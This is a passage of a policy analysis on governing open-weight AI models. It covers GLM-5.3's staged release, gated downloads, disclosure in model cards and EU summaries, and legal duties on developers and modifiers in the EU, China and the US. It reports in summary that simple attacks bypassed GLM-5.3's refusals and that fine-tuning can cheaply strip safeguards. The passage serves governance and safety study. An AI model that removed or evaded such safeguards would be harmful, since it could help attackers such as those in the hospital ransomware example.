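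The policy will be properly tested only when Thinking Machines has a model clearly ahead of other open ones. The company says it still has to work out what evidence would justify each step, how to treat uncertainty, what would halt progress and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it publishes the more detailed framework it has promised, outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed its policy.

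### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

A few weeks later, on 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which was ahead of other open models, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, says that its cyber abilities then developed faster than Z.ai expected, especially in exploiting flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score and well above Kimi K3's.

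Selected security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. Tse and colleagues (three of Tse's co-authors work for Z.ai) describe wider access and an API as the next stage, followed by the weights once the company had finished its safety evaluations. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscription and API prices while the weights were still on hold, so the partners had access less than two weeks before paying customers did.

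According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay set a useful precedent, but Z.ai announced its length at the start, when it couldn't have known what its partners would find. A fixed date is a poor way to decide when to end a pause, because the problems may not be fixed by then.

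Two weeks also gave defenders very little time. It adds only about a tenth to the four to seven months of preparation time implied by AISI's July estimate of the cyber gap. Many organisations take more than two weeks to install an existing patch.

Axios reports Z.ai's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, in software including the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to help defenders by scanning open-source projects for bugs. A developer can run such a service indefinitely without publishing any weights, so this benefit doesn't depend on open release.

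At launch, Z.ai announced that it would screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals are part of the weights. After the release, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The pause had evidently not produced refusals that could withstand attacks after public release. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

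The company kept one control through its licence. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This requirement could cover the largest cloud companies, which are identifiable and likely to comply. It doesn't apply to small hosts with few safeguards, which someone planning an attack would be more likely to use.

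More outside evidence arrived after the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, the security research firm Irregular said that the model had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result from an openly available model. A stored copy of the Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one organisation may download a model many times, but by then there were far too many copies for these findings to change who had the model.

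Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence while it was still withholding the larger model's weights. Delaying only the larger model achieves less if the smaller one has learned many of the same skills. Developers would do better to plan the release stages for a whole family of models together.

### What a gated download achieves if someone leaks the file

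Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which most models stay openly available, but a model that exceeds a safety threshold and has clear scientific value goes only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. They compare this with dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and the UK Biobank, which require researchers to apply for access and protect the data they receive. Such a system needs staff and money for as long as it runs. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

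The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has the same independent chance p of leaking the file, or losing it to a hacker, in a given year. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 18% with 20 recipients, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. The real risk could be higher, because an attacker would look for the recipient with the weakest security or apply for access under a false identity. Meta ran into this problem when it tried to restrict access to its first LLaMA model.

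Gated release is still useful if the model leaks. Defenders and researchers will have had the model for some time before everyone else. The developer also has a list of recipients and could put a different fingerprint in each copy to help identify who leaked it. That should make a university careful, since it could lose access to future models. A leaked file may also spread more slowly than an official release if the major platforms refuse to host it.

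Once the weights leak, though, the gate mainly restricts people who follow rules. A hospital that doesn't qualify for access will go without the model, while a criminal can use the leaked copy. The developer has roughly the risks of public weights without all of the benefits. It should offer a gated download only if it could tolerate the model becoming public, and should test the model as it would for a public release.

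A sandbox is a better choice for a model that fails this test. Özcan and colleagues describe sandboxes as environments where researchers can experiment with a model without direct access to the raw weights. The host can close a researcher's account, and researchers can't accidentally leak the weights because they don't have a copy. Researchers who need to change the weights or study the model's internal activity require a more elaborate arrangement, in which the host runs their tools on its own machines.

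### Split deployment and hardware locking

Some proposals would let people hold part of a model, or a locked copy, without being able to run it freely. In split deployment, the user's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer could stop the service by switching off its part. However, the device and the server have to exchange data for every token, which slows generation. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the developer's part when it is small. Researchers don't know how much of a large model a developer would have to keep back to prevent this.

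Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so a copied file won't run elsewhere. It requires specialised equipment that many smaller organisations can't afford, and Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche applications at best. A developer could also release an encrypted model that needs encrypted inputs, which only the developer can produce. Current systems like this can handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

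Tse and colleagues mention another approach that may suit open release better. During pretraining, the developer tries to confine dangerous abilities to separate modules, then leaves those modules out of the published model. In principle, the developer could offer the complete model to vetted experts through a hosted service while everyone else downloaded a version without those abilities. Researchers have so far demonstrated this approach only on small models.

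## What should developers disclose about how a model was made?

Outsiders can judge a developer's filtering, testing and release decisions only if the developer tells them what it did. Disclosure lets them check whether the developer did the upstream work it claims, and it helps companies choose safer models. It does not stop a malicious user, who gets the same weights regardless of what the developer discloses.

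Developers publish much of this information in a model card, a document that describes the model and usually comes with its weights. Four kinds of information matter for misuse.

| What the developer discloses | Who could act on it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filtering | An auditor | Run the filter on documents that experts have labelled and check the reported error rate |
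| Training and model ancestry | A company adapting the model | Test for flaws already known in the models it came from |
| Test methods and results | A researcher or regulator | Repeat the tests, try a stronger attack or compare the results with a danger threshold |
| Known failures | A company adapting the model | Add a filter for the requests the model handles badly, or choose another model |

A model's ancestry can include models whose weights it doesn't share, because developers often train a model on text that an older model wrote, or have an older model grade its answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes a "hidden heritage problem" in which companies that build on such a model can't tell whether its refusals come from its own developer or from the older model. If researchers find that the older model helps with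 scams when the request is framed as fiction, a bank that knows its own model learned from that one can check for the same weakness. Without disclosure, the bank may have no way to learn of the connection.

### What a useful disclosure contains

The following disclosure is invented, but the developer of a filtered model could write something like it:

> We removed documents about making or strengthening dangerous pathogens from every stage of training. A keyword search flagged documents, and a classifier selected which of those to remove, which came to 1.2% of the collection. On a test set labelled by biologists, the filter caught 96% of hazardous documents and wrongly removed 1% of the others. The model scores 27% on our hazard questions, compared with 25% for guessing and 41% for an unfiltered model of the same size. We then fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, with five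 different settings. The most successful attempt raised the score to 34% and cost about $60 in computing. We did not test the model with a search tool, and we did not filter text in languages other than English.

A researcher could use these figures to repeat the attack with better papers, and a company could compare the 34% with a rival model's result. A public-health laboratory could estimate how much of the removed material was harmless. If the filter removed 1.2% of all documents and wrongly removed 1% of the harmless ones, about five in six of the removed documents were harmless. The laboratory might therefore want to test the model on ordinary biology before relying on it. The last sentence of the disclosure shows where the protection is probably weakest.

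A general warning that the model "may produce harmful content" doesn't help with any of these decisions. It is true of nearly every language model, so it gives no basis for choosing between models. *Current Model Cards*, which audited 500 cards, found that safety sections frequently rely on such warnings without describing what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail.

### What the Transparency Index found

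*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic survey of current practice, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure, because Wan and colleagues made many of the questions stricter and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

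Companies disclosed least about the upstream part of their work, which includes data and computing power, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored at most three each. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without this, outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a test question or reproduced an answer from its training data.

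Developers that publish a model's weights don't always disclose much else. Of the five companies with open-weight flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the transparency index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history.

Even a high score on the index is little evidence of protection against misuse. Three of the 100 questions concern how a company processes its training data, and none covers a filter's error rate or results after adversarial fine-tuning. A company could therefore score very well without publishing most of what the invented disclosure contains.

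### Training-data summaries in the EU

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The six-page form asks for general information about the model, the sources of its data and some details of how the developer processed that data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Its main purpose is to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyrighted work and personal data.

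That purpose makes the form less useful for checking upstream safety work. The form covers how the developer removed illegal content, but a scientific paper about a dangerous virus is usually legal. A developer can therefore complete every required field without saying whether it filtered out such papers. The only obvious place to mention this filtering is an optional box at the end.

Many summaries are also poor by the form's own standard. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for the summaries and grades them. It had found only five by January 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that it had found 80 by early December, and lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the group could find none. One of them is gpt-oss, so outsiders lack this source of information about a model whose data filter had little effect. Several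 of IBM's newer Granite models are also on the list, although an earlier version earned the company a record score on the index.

The grades vary widely. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for the most relevant ones. Some wording left it unclear whether a company had done anything, for example when Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content.

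The summaries were also hard to find. The law firm Slaughter and May says developers must publish them on their own websites and wherever they publicly distribute the model. But the researchers found OpenAI's summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. A company choosing between models is unlikely to look there.

### The documents issued with Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 with a model card, a general statement about training data and an EU summary. The three documents contain very little information about how the company chose and filtered the data.

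Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that data processing "may include" filtering out low-quality material or filtering "to advance safety or other objectives". It doesn't say whether the company removed hazardous material, which subjects any filter covered or how well it worked. The company's *Training Data Documentation* describes general practices "not specific to any single model". In his review, *Inkling*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than those of other American AI companies and the data documentation almost empty.

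Thinking Machines Lab's EU disclosure, *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names the public web archive Common Crawl as a source and says that the company did not train on users' conversations. But the entry for the names of the company's web crawlers is "N/A", and the entry for the most relevant websites lists broad types of content, such as academic and code-related material.

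The summary also doesn't name the other models whose output was used to train Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Developers filling in the form are asked to name any publicly available models that generated their synthetic data, but Thinking Machines answered only that it had used "internal models and third party models". A company adapting Inkling would have to learn from the news or another document that it should look into Kimi's weaknesses too.

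The model card has more information about testing, but it leaves out the results that matter most for an open release. It gives scores for three public tests of whether Inkling, with its safeguards intact, refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It doesn't include scores, test sizes or an account of the training for the copies that Thinking Machines trained not to refuse.

The card says that Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play, and it advises companies to add a filter. This is more useful than a general warning because companies know what to test for. If the card also gave a failure rate, companies could judge how urgently they need the filter.

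Inkling's documentation is not unusually bad. The AI Accountability Lab gave Inkling's summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, deducting points mainly for general answers where the form encourages detail. Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary the group had graded by December scored lower for usefulness.

Good documentation can also get lost when a model moves to another site. NVIDIA's page for Inkling lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed", although the EU summary gives a range for each type of data.

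### Checking the data directly

Outsiders depend much less on a developer's summary when they can inspect the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. Participants at a 2024 workshop held by Partnership on AI and GitHub considered OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia models more open than Meta's Llama 3, partly for this reason. Casper and colleagues note that several open-data projects have also published the software they used to select and clean their text.

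Such openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Apertus is an exception, since its developers released the weights, data and training code.

Others can test a developer's claims about filtering if the training data is open, but reading documents at random is an inefficient way to do it. In the earlier invented example, a filter left 25,000 hazardous documents in a collection of about 475 million, or one in 19,000. An auditor would need to read about 57,000 random documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A better method is to run a second, independently built filter over the whole collection and have experts read what it flags. Researchers can also search the data for test questions, which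 would settle the overlap problem that Wan and colleagues found at every company.

Publishing a dataset does not prove that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else. Outsiders could check by retraining the model, but for a large model that would cost millions of dollars. For less money, they can train small models on the published data and see whether filtering has the effect the developer reports.

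### Would disclosure help attackers?

Developers have good reason to keep a filter's blocklist of technical terms and the documents it removed private. The blocklist would give an attacker useful search terms, and the removed documents are what the attacker would need to retrain the model.

A developer can publish the filter's error rates and the results of its own attacks without releasing the filter or the attacks themselves. These disclosures still help attackers somewhat. An attacker who reads that the filter covered only English, for instance, might try another language. But anyone with the weights can find that gap in an afternoon by asking questions in Russian, while a hospital choosing a model probably won't think to try. Defenders seem to gain more than attackers from disclosures like these.

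### Copyright and trade secrets

The copyright objection is harder to answer, because a company that names its sources may help someone sue it. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it reviewed in August. Companies also regard their choice of data as a trade secret.

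Open Future (2024), a European think tank, replies that companies should not use trade secrets as a blanket excuse for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it, and that auditing depends on this information. For rights holders, disclosure is partly meant to expose companies to claims. That may be fair, but it also explains why companies fill in the form so vaguely.

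Developers can avoid much of this conflict when they disclose information relevant to misuse. The copyright risk comes mainly from listing the data a developer kept, whereas the invented disclosure describes the data it removed and how the model then performed. A developer could publish all of that without naming any websites. Test results and known failures also raise few copyright problems. So fear of lawsuits explains why developers don't list their sources, but it doesn't explain why so few publish a filter's error rate.

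### Empty summaries and confidential audits

A disclosure requirement can also produce uninformative documents, as it has with many of the EU summaries. *Current Model Cards* discusses the related danger of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes information that makes it look careful without making its model safer. Longer forms may not solve these problems. The paper proposes a nine-section template but acknowledges that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform consumers and can crowd out more useful information. It predicts better results here because the readers are technically skilled. A short list of required numbers would probably help more, since a missing error rate is easier to spot than a vague paragraph.

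Numbers can also be wrong or selective, so somebody has to check them. A developer could confidentially give an independent auditor its blocklist, removed documents and full list of sources. The auditor would test the filter and publish the error rate it found and a description of what it examined. This would address much of the concern about attackers and trade secrets, provided the auditor can keep the material secure.

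Regulators can already obtain some information by requesting it from developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. But a company adapting an open model can't read what the developer told a regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that companies increasingly share information privately, and argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

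Auditors with access also need to know what to look for. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that regulators still rely partly on developers to define safety and to judge when they have tested enough. A filter could catch 99% of the documents its developer calls hazardous and still miss most of those a biologist would worry about. The developer should therefore publish its definition of hazardous material, at least in general terms, even if only the auditor sees the documents.

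## Who should carry the legal duties, and what if some developers refuse?

Most developers that filter their data, test modified copies or stage a release do so voluntarily. A government that wants to make these measures compulsory has to decide who has the legal duty to take them, because an open-weight model often passes through several people or organizations before someone uses it to cause harm.

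Suppose a company publishes the weights of a language model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A programmer in another country removes the refusals, trains the model further on hacking and uploads the new version to a hosting platform. An attacker downloads that version and uses it to lock a hospital's patient records. The attack is a crime in almost every country. It is harder to say what the law should have required of the company and the programmer beforehand, and who should compensate the hospital if nobody can find the attacker.

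Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine three options for governments: regulating the people who modify models, making the original developer reduce the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They write mainly about the EU and the UK, and consider closed models with fine-tuning services as well as open ones.

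### Regulating the people who modify models

A direct duty on modifiers would let a regulator act against the programmer without going through the company. But it could cover a very large number of people, most of whom pose no particular danger. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them modified versions of others.

Williams and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the duty to people who modify a model that is already regulated. It would apply if they knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or if they had some other reason to think their modification could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. They would then have to register with an authority, describe the change, and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

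The programmer in the hospital case knowingly removed the refusals, so the duty would apply if the original model was regulated. Someone who wants to help criminals won't register, but failing to register would itself be an offence, which the authorities could pursue without proving that the programmer knew about the hospital. A hosting platform would also have a clear reason to remove the file. This works much better if the programmer uses a real name and lives in a country that enforces the rule.

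Companies are easier to regulate this way, but a company that accidentally weakens safeguards might not meet either of the last two conditions. Even if it did, it might know too little about the original model to test the new version properly, so duties on modifiers work only if original developers disclose enough about their models.

Williams and colleagues also suggest a possible exemption for modifiers when the original developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. One good worst-case evaluation before release could then spare thousands of modifiers from doing their own.

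### Regulating the original developer

The second option puts the duty on a few companies that regulators can find and that can usually afford to comply. Williams and colleagues list several duties a government could impose but acknowledge that many would be impractical for open models.

| Duty on the original developer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test what likely modifications could do | Possible | Possible before release |
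| Leave a safety margin for modifications | Possible | Possible before release |
| Tell modifiers about the model's limits and risks | Possible | Possible before and after release |
| Check customers before they modify the model | Possible | Only for gated downloads, whose recipients can pass on the file |
| Detect dangerous fine-tuning and revoke access | Possible, though customers may disguise their data | Impossible on private copies |
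| Limit how much fine-tuning people do | Possible | Impossible on private copies |
| Forbid dangerous modifications in the licence | Possible, because the host can close an account | Rarely enforceable |

In the hospital case, only the duties to test and to leave a safety margin could have kept the model away from the attacker. If the company had trained a copy on hacking and found it too dangerous, it could have withheld the weights. But if the company tested the model competently and still underestimated it, the company has met its duty, and the regulator has no power over the programmer who made the dangerous version.

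A company might also evade a rule that covers only original developers by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training. Williams and colleagues suggest preventing this by holding responsible whoever has economic control of the work. They also worry that a developer that has to answer for every modification may forbid them all, which would protect it legally but deprive hospitals and researchers of useful versions.

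### Relying on guidance and liability law

Under the third option, the hospital would mostly have to rely on negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Its best case is against the attacker, whom it probably can't find. It has a fairly good case against the programmer, because anyone who removes a model's refusals and trains it to hack can foresee what some people will do with it. But the programmer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

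The company is easy to find and has money, but the case against it is the weakest. The hospital would have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the attack. The company could answer that two other people made the decisive choices, and that the attacker could have used a different open model. The hospital may not be able to prove which model the attacker used.

These obstacles reduce the incentive liability gives a developer. Suppose such an attack costs a hospital $10 million and the hospital has a 5% chance of winning full damages from the developer. The developer's expected cost is $500,000 per attack. If a thorough $1 million test before release would prevent the harm, the developer saves money by testing only if it expects more than two such attacks. Society would gain from the test even if it prevented only one attack.

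Legislators could strengthen the incentive by requiring courts to presume that the developer was responsible unless it could prove otherwise. Williams and colleagues mention this reform without analysing it. The reform would fit well with official guidance on testing, because a developer could use its test records to show it had been careful. Without the reform, courts would have to work out the standard case by case, which is slow.

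Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, ensuring that any rules for original developers cover the risks of modification, and regulating modifiers only if serious harm continues. In March 2025 they found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The case for acting against modifiers is now much stronger for image generators altered to produce child abuse material. The UK's planned offence covers people who adapt such models, regardless of what the original developer did.

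### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly follows the second option, placing duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, who is usually the original developer. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that they don't have to prepare certain technical documentation or give information to companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content, but neither does much to prevent misuse. The exemption applies only to models released under a free and open-source licence, so publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify.

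A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Evaluating the model and assessing and reducing its risks can still make a difference when the model is open. Protection against theft matters only until publication, and the provider may never hear about incidents involving a downloaded model.

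Under the Act, someone who modifies an existing model can also become the provider of a new one, but in March 2025 Williams and colleagues found it unclear when this would happen. That July, the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative test. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties are generally limited to the modification.

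This threshold exempts almost everyone who adapts a model for ordinary purposes, but it also exempts the programmer in the hospital case. Crossing it with gpt-oss-120b would take about 700,000 processor-hours and cost a million dollars or more, while removing a model's refusals can cost tens of dollars. Adding skills can be cheap too. Williams and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found that most of the improvements they studied raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Williams and colleagues' proposed test avoids this problem because it treats the removal of safeguards as a separate criterion.

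Other EU rules can apply to someone who modifies a model because of what the modified model is for. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent doesn't depend on how much computing power somebody used. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product and a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so an injured patient might be able to use it but the hospital couldn't. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts haven't yet decided whether a model is defective merely because others can remove its safeguards.

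### China

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that runs a public chatbot there has to comply. The rules are much less useful against a modified copy that somebody runs privately or in another country.

China's main guidance on wider AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. It comes from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and isn't a statute. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends closer cooperation between developers of open-source models and the communities that use them, including on disclosing risks, clearly listing forbidden uses and clarifying security duties to prevent misuse.

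This approach shares responsibility between the original developer and the people who distribute and modify its model. In the hospital case, a list of forbidden uses would probably not have stopped the programmer or the attacker. Cooperation with the hosting platform could have helped more if the platform had recognised the altered version and removed it quickly. But voluntary guidance gives the hospital no obvious right to compensation, and a developer that ignores the guidance may face no penalty.

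Guidance can still strongly influence large companies that need good relations with regulators. Chinese companies make the most capable open models, so a standard they actually followed could affect misuse abroad more than many foreign laws.

### The United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks increased. That was reasonable when open models were much weaker at hacking than they are now.

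The Trump administration, by contrast, reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models in early August 2026 but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government's risk review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chip company Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association to prevent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

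MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the government should review them. He points to Meta, which offered its Muse Spark 1.1 model as a closed service and planned to release the weights of version 1.2. It would make little sense to test the newer version less thoroughly because Meta intended to publish it. Excluding open models from review also gives developers a bad incentive, since a company could avoid review by releasing the weights, which it can't undo. The government still tests some open models, as it did with Kimi K3 before the weights came out.

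By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies |
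| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

It is unclear how far these proposals would cover open weights. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions them. Coverage will depend on how each bill defines its terms. If "release" includes publishing the weights, MONITOR's approval rule would work well for an American open model, because the decision would come while the developer still had the only copy. If "release" covers only services offered to customers, the rule could miss open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

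The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. For an open model, that power would be most useful in the days or weeks between its announcement and publication. Most of the act's other measures would start only after 18 months. Several generations of open models could appear in that time, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 and its much more capable successor less than four months apart.

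The draft makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to describe an AI agent that breaks into another company's system without instructions. It fits the hospital case poorly because the attacker intended the break-in. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The act could help the hospital if it made causation easier to prove after two other people had intervened.

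State laws remain important because none of the three main bills would override the stronger ones. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, criticises rules based on the assumption that one company develops a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. California's 2024 requirement that developers revoke a licence within 96 hours relied on much the same assumption. Slater reports that open-source developers have since persuaded California's legislators to change some proposals without giving up the safety goals.

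### If one capable developer refuses

Even a well-designed law may not cover every capable developer. If one that isn't covered publishes a powerful model without filtering or serious testing, people who want an unrestricted model can choose that one. Developers that took precautions will have spent money and made their models slightly less useful, while determined attackers lose very little.

Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates the problem. Filtering cut the model's score on exploit tasks by 9.5 points, which left it below DeepSeek's open model. But an attacker could switch to DeepSeek's model, so filtering Kimi lowered the best score available to them by only 4.8 points. If DeepSeek's model had matched the unfiltered Kimi, filtering would not have lowered that score at all. This evidence comes from a single test, which Moonshot ran on its own model.

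Refusal may also spread. Most people who want an unrestricted model have lawful reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If they move to the developer with the fewest restrictions, its competitors will be under pressure to drop their precautions.

One reply is that delay has value. If the most capable developer doesn't release its model openly and the developer that refuses is four months behind, defenders get about four months before attackers have an open model that strong. They can use the time to find and repair flaws, as some did while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. This argument is good for cybersecurity, provided organisations install the repairs. It is weaker for sexual images made without consent, since potential victims can do little with four extra months. It fails if the developer that refuses is in the lead.

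Another reply is that few developers can train such models. A government or industry group can negotiate with five companies much more easily than with five thousand. But even with only five developers, each must be very likely to comply for all of them to do so. If each has an independent 20% chance of skipping upstream measures, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. Reducing each developer's chance to 5% lowers that figure to 23%. Companies watch one another, so their real decisions aren't independent, and this could make either compliance or refusal more common.

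The list of capable companies also grows as training methods improve. Only a few may be able to build this year's strongest model, but many more will be able to match it in two or three years. Having so few companies at first therefore makes it possible to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but not to prevent it permanently.

A more hopeful reply is that Chinese and Western developers are starting to share norms. Before publishing their framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai discussed open-weight risks with outside experts at workshops in Paris and Shanghai. FAR.AI, an American safety research group, co-hosted the Shanghai workshop. Casper, who led much of the Western research on tampering, gave Concordia AI and Z.ai feedback. The framework treats a worst-case evaluation with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before open release, and OpenAI had already done one for gpt-oss. Moonshot's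 filtering and Thinking Machines' staged policy also suggest that norms are converging.

These are encouraging signs, but the norms are still weak. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, yet the model's refusals still failed under attack after release. Companies can also agree that testing is necessary but disagree about which results should stop a release. A norm is much more convincing once a company has given up a profitable release because of it, and no developer of a leading open model has publicly done that.

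Governments could also pressure a developer that refuses. MacCarthy proposes making safety review a condition of access to the American market for all models, foreign and domestic. A model that failed could not legally appear on Hugging Face or run on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He accepts that some people would still get it, but compares the rule to gun control, which can improve public safety without disarming every criminal.

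The comparison is only partly convincing, because people can copy a model almost for free, which they can't do with a gun. Still, the proposal would work fairly well against the largest models, which most people can run only on rented servers. Losing American customers would also matter to a commercial developer. EU law already has some effect of this kind, as DeepSeek published a training summary for the EU, though a poor one. MacCarthy recognises that facilities outside American jurisdiction would remain a problem and recommends cooperation with China on narrow technical risks.

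### What heavier duties would cost

Strict upstream rules would also prevent or delay many useful releases. The debate became public in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights, which Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later and that Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not support a ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

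Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Those interests are a reason to look closely at their arguments, but the benefits of open models are still real.

Research is probably the clearest benefit of open weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally often need its weights, which an ordinary hosted service doesn't provide. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, repeat its experiments and look for biases it missed. Much of the evidence about weak safeguards exists because researchers could download models and attack them. A rule that kept more models closed would leave the public more dependent on what developers chose to reveal.

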